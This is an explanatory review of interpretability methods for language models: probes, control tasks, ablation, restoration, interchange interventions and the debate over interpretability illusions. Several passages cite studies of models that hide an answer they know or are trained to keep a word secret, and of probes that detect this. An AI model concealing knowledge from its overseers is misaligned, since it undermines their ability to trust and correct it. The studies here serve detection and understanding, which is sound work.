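K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

A researcher can score a model's candidate answers using its outputs or a probe of its internal representations, then measure how often each method scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe does this clearly more often than every possible score based on outputs. One test question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name is easy to confuse with that of a BMW engine. Two correct and four incorrect answers gave eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs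 correctly, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The full study used about 1,700 questions and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one by hand if it was missing. The probe's K exceeded the best output score by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

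This is good evidence that sampling answers can miss knowledge that a probe finds. It is weaker evidence that no output shows the knowledge, because Gekhman and colleagues tried only three output scores. Asking the model whether an answer was true beat the other two scores in every setting, and a better question might have further narrowed the gap with the probe. They also trained the probe on answers labelled correct or incorrect, an advantage the output scores did not have.

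### When the knowledge is already in the outputs

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (September 2026) described a case where most of the apparently hidden knowledge was in the outputs. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even on argument structures absent from the probe's training data.

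The margin explains this. Here it is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". If the model has to choose one of the two, its answer depends only on whether the margin is above zero. Suppose the model in the invented case has a margin of 2.1 for "A" over "B" when A is safer, and 1.4 when A is riskier. It answers "A" both times, even though its preference for A is weaker when A is riskier. If the cutoff were 1.75 instead of 0, it would choose the safer option both times.

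Villuri and colleagues found the same pattern. The margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, but it was so far above zero that the model always answered "YES". Moving the cutoff to a value fitted on other argument structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 82%. The probe's AUC was still higher than the margin's, by 0.076 for this model but by only 0.008 for the version with eight billion parameters.

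They distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information:

| Diagnosis | Does the margin separate the cases? | Does a probe? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | A new cutoff or a better prompt |
| Concealed | No | Yes | A method with access to the activations |
| Absent | No | No | Nothing these probes could recover |

To check that their method could detect when a representation was absent, they described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. On long paths, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, both close to chance (0.5), so there was almost nothing to recover. On short paths, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe.

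A bad cutoff cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on how answers to the same question rank against each other, and moving a cutoff does not change their order. But Villuri and colleagues found that, in studies of freely written answers, ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Researchers should therefore not credit a model with hidden knowledge unless the probe outperforms a baseline that uses only the answer text.

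The word "internal" can also mislead. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tracked a Classical Chinese model through training and used perplexity to measure its internal knowledge. But perplexity is calculated from the model's outputs, the probabilities it gives to words.

### Abilities that interventions reveal during training

Park and colleagues intervened on models instead of only reading their internal representations. They trained small image generators, not language models, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When they strengthened the component for "blue" inside the model, every run succeeded from about 6,000 steps. With photographs of faces, after two million training steps,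 prompts still failed to produce women wearing hats, but an intervention succeeded.

The intervention on the circles did not work before about 6,000 steps, which suggests that it used an ability the model had learned rather than simply supplying the answer. But exaggerating the colour in the input began to work at about the same point, so a better behavioural test would also have found this ability.

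A concept that can be read from a model can't always be used to steer it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) followed a language model through training and found that the model represented concepts such as anger well before steering could make it express them.

### An ability located but not released

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xining Xun detected a suppressed ability in a small transformer and tried to restore it. The model had 25.7 million parameters and was trained on invented causal systems. Each prompt gave observations of a system and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a certain value. In some systems, X and Y rise together even though raising X lowers Y. On new systems with misleading correlations like this, the model followed the correlation, although a probe could read the causal structure from its activations. Xun's earlier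 paper on the same model, *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), found that doubling the evidence from interventions did not help, but erasing the observations made the model follow the true effect in 7 of 9 systems. The model could use causal evidence, but did not do so when the observations were present.

Xun fixed the thresholds, the test sets and the wording of each possible conclusion before collecting data for the new study. Three preliminary tests failed, including the one with too few measurable cases. In another, a probe's AUC for distinguishing types of system fell from 0.96 to 0.37, worse than guessing, when it was tested on a type left out of its training.

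Xun then screened 608 systems and found 48 that met the conditions for localization. In each, Xun replaced the activations at the observation positions with those from a run without the suppression. At the best site, in layers 2 and 3, this produced on average 0.889 of the change in behaviour that removing the observations produces. The same replacement at other positions in those layers scored 0.563 lower. Both results passed the thresholds.

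The replacement activations appear to come from a run without the observations, so the transplant may work mainly by deleting the misleading evidence. Its success shows that the suppression depends on those positions, but not that a representation of causal structure there drives the answer.

A practical repair also needs a way to tell when to intervene. Xun built a detector that raised no false alarms during calibration. On new data, it triggered on none of the 2,400 answers that needed the intervention, so the "repaired" model behaved the same as the original on all of them. It also triggered on about 7% of the answers that did not need intervention. Xun first concluded that the intervention had run but had not helped, and corrected this only after checking the record for each answer.

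Next, Xun removed the detector and added a vector to the model's activations on every prompt. The vector was the average activation without the observations minus the average with them. Xun then fitted a line relating the effect implied by the model's answers to the true effect. A perfect model would have an intercept of 0, and Xun's threshold for success was 0.08. The intercept fell from 0.382 without the intervention to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength. The model still got the sign wrong in 21 of the 27 systems where the true effect was negative, down from 25.

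Xun concludes that linear directions at this site cannot release the ability. The experiment does not establish this for every linear intervention, because Xun tried only two strengths and averaged the vector over positions, while the transplant restored each position separately. At a single layer, adding the exact difference at each position would reproduce the transplant, so the averaging may explain the shortfall. More strength might not have helped, since the slope of the fitted line, which should be 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

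*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a similar split in other language models. One direction separated real from fake items perfectly, but the direction that changed the models' behaviour separated them with an AUC of only about 0.7.

### What a failed test leaves open

None of these studies supports the claim that a representation drives a behaviour the model does not show. But a failed test does not mean that the representation is absent, and the team can still make two weaker claims.

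The team can claim decodability, which means that a probe of a stated kind can read the property from the activations. It should compare the probe's performance with how well the property can be predicted from the prompt alone. In the logic problems, simple word overlap reached an AUC of 0.76. It is also useful to test the probe on a model that lacks the knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gave eight models questions with candidate answers and read from their activations which answer each model recognised as correct. Balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87, where chance was 0.25. Accuracy stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but after unlearning, a form of training meant to delete knowledge, it fell to the level found for questions whose answers the model did not know.

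The team can also claim that the model has a latent ability that appears under a stated intervention, for example "without the observations, this model follows the true effect in 7 of 9 systems". The claim has to name the intervention because a strong enough one can supply the answer itself. Adding a vector that favours "Paris" will make a model answer "Paris" whether or not it knows the capital of France. So the team should try the same intervention on a model without the ability, as Park and colleagues did with models from early in training.

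### Revising the test without tuning it until the model passes

A team that suspects its test is flawed can revise it, but a pass is weak evidence if the team keeps revising until it gets one. Suppose a model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing any one version. If the team tries ten independent versions, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The team should instead write a short list of revisions before trying any of them. The list might contain three wordings, a forced choice, a set of worked examples and a fitted cutoff. The team can compare them on development items, choose one, and run it once on new items with the original pass mark. It should report every version it tried.

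A revision can also teach the model the behaviour it is meant to reveal. If the safer option is correct in every worked example, the model may learn from the prompt to choose it. The examples should show the format of the task without favouring the safer option. If the model then passes only with worked examples, the causal claim applies only to prompts that include them.

### When the failure is the behaviour to explain

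Some failures are too consistent to come from a lack of ability. Xun's model got the sign wrong in 25 of 27 systems, whereas guessing would get about half wrong. To study what causes the failure, the team needs a separate behavioural test. The model should fail reliably in one condition and succeed on the same items in another, such as with and without the misleading observations.

The ability may also show up in a different task. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used models trained to keep a word secret. To check that a model had learned its word, the researchers asked it for an obvious hint and had GPT-4 rate how closely 1,000 such responses related to the word. If a model gives good hints but never outputs the word, it has learned the word, and researchers need to explain why it does not output it.

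*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used prompts that told models to avoid a concept. The models complied, but probes could still read the concept from the activations with an AUC of 0.86. A prompt that forbids a concept usually names it, which makes this result less surprising, so the study included indirect wordings as a control. Even if the concept remains represented, that doesn't explain why the model avoids it, so the causal claim should be about the mechanism that keeps the concept out of the answer. Disabling that mechanism should bring the concept back into the answer, while leaving answers to prompts without the prohibition unchanged.

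## What do decoding, ablation, restoration and transfer each establish?

Once a model has passed its behavioural test, researchers can look for the cause of the behaviour in its activations. They use four kinds of evidence: decoding with a probe, ablation, restoration and transfer. A component can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Restoration means putting back what an ablation removed, usually at only some token positions, to find out where the behaviour depends on it. Transfer means patching an activation from one prompt into another to find out whether its content carries over.

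### Decoding and control tasks

An accurate probe may have learned the property from its training labels instead of finding it in the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word with one of 45 tags such as "noun" or "verb". They made a control task from the same sentences by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it the same throughout, so "cat" might be tagged "adverb" in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

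A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units had the highest accuracy on the real tags, but it could learn random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

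Random tags are not always the right baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probing needs baselines but objects to the way Hewitt and Liang built theirs. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in their control task it always has the same tag. The task therefore tests only memorization and does not resemble language.

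One response is to build the control around the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would work when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

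A probe can be highly selective even if it detects something other than the target property. In the invented case, a probe that detected only the order of the options would be highly selective, because random labels have no relation to either risk or order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

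### Readable does not mean used

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read from it. They studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

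Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because the model could see the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
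| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so the damage did not come only from losing so many dimensions. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because the procedure removed nearly the whole activation and the random control did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT back the correct labels and retrained its output step. Accuracy then returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so removing that property had evidently removed other information too.

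Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing a property, but the study tested only six properties, so it could have detected only a very strong correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can leave readable information unused.

Even there, the result applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the boundaries from middle layers did reduce its accuracy. Their method removes only what a linear classifier can read. After they removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The information had remained in some other form, and later layers made it readable again.

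### Ablation shows dependence, not content

Ablation resembles lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the effects of damaging it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the simplest causal model of such an experiment, which has an input, an output and a two-valued variable for whether the component is intact. Because this causal model doesn't represent what information the component carries, an ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component without showing that the component carries information specific to that behaviour. For example, removing a car's battery stops the windscreen wipers, but the battery only supplies their power.

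In a study from June 2026, a researcher looked for attention heads that carry a computation, such as addition, in three instruction-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters (one each from Qwen, Llama and Mistral). The prompts covered five families of computation, with 25 items each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying numbers as odd or prime, ordering dates, and adding or subtracting hours. Questions about facts served as a control. The researcher set each head's output to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer dropped. A head's selectivity for a family is the drop on that family minus the largest drop on any other. The researcher then ran further tests on the five most selective heads for each model and family.

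Some of Qwen's arithmetic answers depended on one head in layer 23, but the head was not specific to arithmetic. Removing it lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.26, and by that measure it did much less damage elsewhere. But removing it also turned 10% of the answers in another task family from right to wrong, compared with 9.2% of 120 arithmetic answers.

### Restoration shows where the model needs a component

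After an ablation, a researcher can put the component's original activation back at some token positions and measure the recovery:

recovery = (damage − remaining damage) / damage

If an ablation lowers a log-probability by 1.0, and after the restoration it is still 0.18 below its original value, the recovery is 0.82. This measure uses an activation from the same prompt, whereas the restoration score R compares two prompts. Restoring the activation at every position undoes the ablation, so the recovery has to be 1. The test is informative only when the researcher restores some positions and not others.

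For the head in layer 23, restoring its saved activation at the positions where Qwen produces the answer undid all the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions undid only 2%. The head was therefore needed while Qwen was producing the answer, not while it was processing the prompt. But the saved activation contains everything the head computed, so restoring it doesn't show which part mattered.

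### Interchange interventions

To test what an activation carries, a researcher has to move it to a prompt where its content would make a difference. An interchange intervention does this and compares the model with a proposed algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) uses a task with four objects, split into two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two results agree.

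The researcher chooses one variable in the algorithm, such as "the first pair matches", a place in the network that might hold it, and two inputs, called the base and the source. For example, the base could be (A, B, C, D) and the source (A, A, B, B). If the algorithm runs on the base but takes the value of "the first pair matches" from the source, the first pair counts as matching and the second does not, so the answer becomes "false". The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by patching the activation at the chosen place from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network also outputs "false".

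These two inputs make a strong test because the answer to both is "true". The output would stay "true" if the activation carried only the source's answer or no information at all.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In this invented example, it is 3/4:

| Base | Source | Prediction after the swap | Network's output | Match? |
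|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B, C, D), true | (A, A, B, B) | False | False | Yes |
| (A, A, B, B), true | (A, B, C, D) | False | True | No |
| (A, A, B, C), false | (A, B, C, C) | True | True | Yes |
| (A, A, B, B), true | (C, C, A, B) | True | True | Yes |

The last row is a weak test. The first pair matches in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts no change, and a swap with no effect would pass. If half of all swaps were like this, a place that held nothing relevant would score 50%, so researchers should also report the accuracy on swaps where the algorithm predicts a change. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. In a large model, researchers can try only a sample of these interventions.

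### Learning which subspace to swap

Swapping individual neurons can fail even when the network follows the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true (1 means true and 0 means false). It has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The base here is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the first neuron held the first input, copying its value from the source to the base should change the answer to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

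The swap fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activation back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. If the researcher swaps the x₁ coordinate and then reverses the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

In a large model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. Let R be a rotation matrix, and let P be a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The new activation is:

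h_new = R⁻¹(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

Here I is the identity matrix, so I − P keeps the coordinates that P removes. The search adjusts R to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions, without changing the network's weights. The researcher has to choose k, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns k too, and applies that version to the language model Alpaca.

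On the four-object task, distributed alignment search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer of a small trained network. The best result from swapping groups of neurons was 0.73. For a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, the search scored at most 0.55 in any layer, against a chance level of about 0.50. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so they could overstate how well the rotation works on new inputs.

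Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that decides whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in one word. For example, if a man is in a taxi, he is also in a car. The search found a subspace in layer 9 that appeared to hold whether one word entails the other, again with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second search inside that subspace split it into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the pair "taxi" and "car" there, not the relation between them. The same check on the four-object network scored about 0.51, so that network did appear to represent whether the first pair matched. The first search could not distinguish these two cases because it scored 1.00 in both.

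When run on untrained networks, which answer at chance, the search gained nothing with a small hidden layer, but its score rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the 16-number input. Researchers should therefore run the same search on an untrained network of the same size. A learned subspace can also produce the predicted answers by a route the model does not normally use.

### Four tests on the same attention heads

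The June 2026 study shows how far these kinds of evidence can diverge, most clearly for Qwen's ability to add and subtract hours. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other family was 0.486 nats. For the top-ranked head alone, restoring the second half of the prompt recovered 82% of the damage, and restoring the answer positions recovered 6%.

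Probes also decoded the family of computation from selected heads, with accuracies from 0.76 to 0.93. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Even so, a researcher with only these three results might conclude that the top-ranked head reads the question and carries the instruction to add or subtract.

The transfer test contradicts this. Suppose the source prompt asks for the time three hours after 5:00, and the target prompt asks for the time three hours before. If the head carries "add", patching its activation from the source into the target should make 8:00 more likely. In the study, patches from addition prompts raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, multiplying its probability by about 3.4.

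This would look like a success without the control, in which the source was another subtraction prompt with no instruction to add. The control patch also raised the log-probability of the addition answer, by 1.338. Patching all five heads raised it by 1.328 from addition prompts and by 1.600 from the control. Impossible answers also became more likely, so the patches seem to have carried over general features of the source prompt. Before the patch, Qwen ranked the right answer first on only 62.5% of these prompts, so a strict capability gate might have excluded this case.

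The study used four controls, and each tests a different explanation for the effect of a patch.

| Control | What the researcher patches in | What an equally large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | An activation from a prompt that asks for the same computation as the target | The patch carries general context |
| Same answer | An activation from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The patch carries the answer or general context |
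| Random | A random change of the same size | Any disturbance of that size would do |
| Same prompt | The target's own activation | The patching code is faulty |

The researcher ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and found no clean transfer in any of them. Some heads had no effect in this test. For example, one head in Mistral had a recovery of 1.02 on questions about dates, but moving its activation to another prompt changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001. Other patches had effects no larger than the controls'. On number comparisons in Mistral, patching five heads reduced the share of right answers from 73% to 65%, while the same-answer control reduced it to 60%.

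A null result like this is informative only if the method can detect a transfer when there is one. As a positive control, the researcher added a function vector, a direction known to make a model perform a task, to Qwen's activations on prompts that did not specify the task. This raised success on number comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The patches between heads also had to override an explicit instruction, so the control does not show that the method could have detected a transfer in that case.

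A second positive control came closer. The researcher trained three two-layer models to add and subtract, each from a different random starting point. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation in a compact form that could be moved between prompts. Intervening on that model raised the rate at which it overrode the instruction from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest matched control. An override is therefore possible in at least one small model, but the intervention used the residual stream, so it doesn't test whether the method works on attention heads.

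The researcher also tried two-step problems, such as (a + b) × c, in case Qwen stores the operation only when it has to combine several. A direction separated addition from subtraction very clearly, but steering with it produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result. For the multiplication problems, steering one way hardly affected the model, so that zero is weaker evidence. The study also had no positive control at this layer.

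The evidence shows that a head can pass ablation, decoding and restoration tests without carrying a computation that transfers to another prompt. The researcher does not claim that these models lack a portable representation of the operation, because it could be in feed-forward networks, the residual stream or groups of heads, which the main transfer tests did not cover. The study also used fixed prompt templates and did not include larger models or models built for reasoning.

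### Combining the tests

The invented team could use all four kinds of evidence. Suppose it proposes that the model determines which option is riskier and whether that option pays far more, then chooses the safer option unless the riskier one pays far more. In the base prompt, A is riskier and pays only slightly more. In the source prompt, B is riskier but pays far more. The model answers "B" to both. If the team takes the activation that supposedly holds "which option is riskier" from the source prompt and uses it to replace only the matching activation in the base prompt, the proposed algorithm implies that the model will answer "A".

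In the strongest result, such swaps would produce the predicted answers on new prompts much more often than any matched control. A selective probe should also be able to decode which option is riskier from the same activations. Ablating them should make the model's choices depend less on risk without harming its performance on unrelated tasks, and restoring them at the positions where the model compares the options should bring that dependence back. The team could then say that, on prompts of this kind, these activations play the same role in the model as the variable "which option is riskier" plays in the algorithm.

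The swap comes closest to testing that claim directly, but the team still needs the other results. A successful swap shows what the activation can do in another prompt, but the model may not rely on it in ordinary runs. Ablation tests that reliance, although the model may normally rely on the activation even if removing it doesn't change the behaviour, because another pathway may take over. Restoration narrows down where the model needs the activation. The probe tests whether the activation varies with risk across ordinary prompts, without intervention.

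## How can an intervention succeed without revealing the mechanism?

A swap can produce the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts and still mislead the researcher. It may open a route to the output that the model does not use in ordinary runs. It may also act through one of the model's usual routes, when many others would have passed the same test.

### The dormant pathway

Suppose one component of a model computes only two numbers, and the rest of the model uses only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on a prompt where option A is riskier and (−1, 0) on a prompt where option B is riskier. The first number separates the prompts perfectly, but the second, which is the only one that can change the output, is 0 on both. If researchers replace the whole activation on the first prompt with the one from the second, (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0) and the output stays at 0.

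Now the team patches only along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The first activation's component along v is 1/√2 and the second's is −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 times v, which is (−1, −1). This gives (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1), and the output changes from 0 to −1. The two activations differ only in their first number, but the patch transfers part of that difference to the second number. Patching either number alone would not have changed the output.

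*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this effect as an interpretability illusion. It calls the first number causally disconnected, because no value of it affects the output, and the second dormant, because it could affect the output but does not vary between ordinary prompts. A search that rewards large effects will tend to find directions that mix the two. In the example, patching along a direction at angle θ to the first axis changes the output by −sin 2θ, which is largest in magnitude at 45 degrees, where the two parts have equal weight.

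Transformers can have many disconnected directions. A feed-forward network in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and then projects them down to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation don't affect any later computation.

The example suggests two checks. The team can remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along the rest, which here is (0, 1) and has no effect. It can also swap the component's whole activation. If patching along the learned direction changes the output but neither check does, the patch probably works through a dormant pathway.

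### What the checks found in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues applied these checks to the "Mary and John" task, in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person who appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

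The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in that feed-forward network and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured what percentage of the model's margin for the right name each patch removed. At 100%, the model no longer favours the right name on average, and above 100% it favours the wrong one.

| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
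|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The direction in the feed-forward network fails both checks. Swapping the whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both, although the check for disconnected parts is less exact there. Every part of the residual stream connects to something later, so the researchers counted a part as disconnected if three important heads did not read it.

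The test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random numbers. Such a direction needs only a signal passing through the residual stream and a layer wide enough to supply the two parts. The researchers therefore expect one in most feed-forward networks between two communicating components.

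Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation had almost no effect. This may explain the earlier finding that changing a layer's weights can edit a fact the layer does not seem to store. They show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

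### The reply

Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the arithmetic but argue that it describes ordinary distributed computation. The activations in a layer vary along whatever directions earlier layers write to, and there is no reason to expect those directions to exclude the ones that the next layer ignores, so a good representation can have a disconnected part.

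They support this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the one that carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching with the remainder gives only 1.8, so the first check seems to reject the correct direction.

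This objection depends on patching along the remainder without rescaling it to length one. Rescaling is normal when patching along a direction, and the original check patches along the line that the remainder spans. In this network, rescaling removes the drop, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the drop larger. The activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The rescaled check also gives 5 for (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as illusory here. So the check does not reject the good direction, but it cannot distinguish it from the bad one. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the three coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions.

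Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. After patching along the direction in the feed-forward network, GPT-2 gave the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a null result. They note that a patch can remove half of a margin without changing behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin falls by about half but the answer stays the same. They are right that the fraction of the margin removed can mislead, but the margin on this task averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Several components usually contribute to a behaviour, and three effects of this size would together reverse the answer.

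Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. In that experiment, the researchers learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the result may show only that some patch can make the model return the source's answer.

The reply also reports evidence that computation in GPT-2 is distributed. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 transferred name position in about 70% of swaps, but directions fitted to any single attention head in that layer never transferred it. Directions that spanned several heads did better. Someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that none carried the information.

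The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. One can describe the feed-forward network as taking no part in the task, or as containing two signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that these descriptions are hard to separate in principle, but find exact cancellation in layer after layer implausible, especially as it also appears with random weights. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation, because a direction that predicts and controls outputs is useful whichever description is right. For a claim about what drives ordinary behaviour, the description without cancelling signals is safer. If swapping everything a component computed on one prompt for what it computed on another leaves the answer unchanged, the difference between the prompts probably did not affect the answer through that component.

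### When a part does more than the whole

In the two-number example, the direction at right angles to v is (1, −1)/√2. Patching along it gives (0, 1), so the output rises by 1, whereas patching along v lowered it by 1. The two effects add up to 0, which is the effect of swapping the whole activation.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves a general version of this. When a researcher splits an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. The approximation is good when the change in the output is roughly proportional to the change in the activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

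Published results often contain exaggerated effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating features, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Its usual training objective keeps rewarding greater confidence in the target answer, which favours directions with exaggerated effects, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the search has isolated the feature more cleanly.

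Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as swapping the prompt. With film reviews and the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as changing the review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the search objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of changing the prompt instead of exceeding it. Earlier in the network, the usual search also found effects where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect, which is what a dormant pathway would produce.

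By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is exaggerated, since intervening on the direction removed 140.7% of the margin, while intervening on the whole activation removed 123.6%. The direction may still encode name position, but the extra 17 percentage points are not evidence that it does. Researchers who report the effect of a learned direction should also report the effect of the whole activation.

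### Three other ways to be misled

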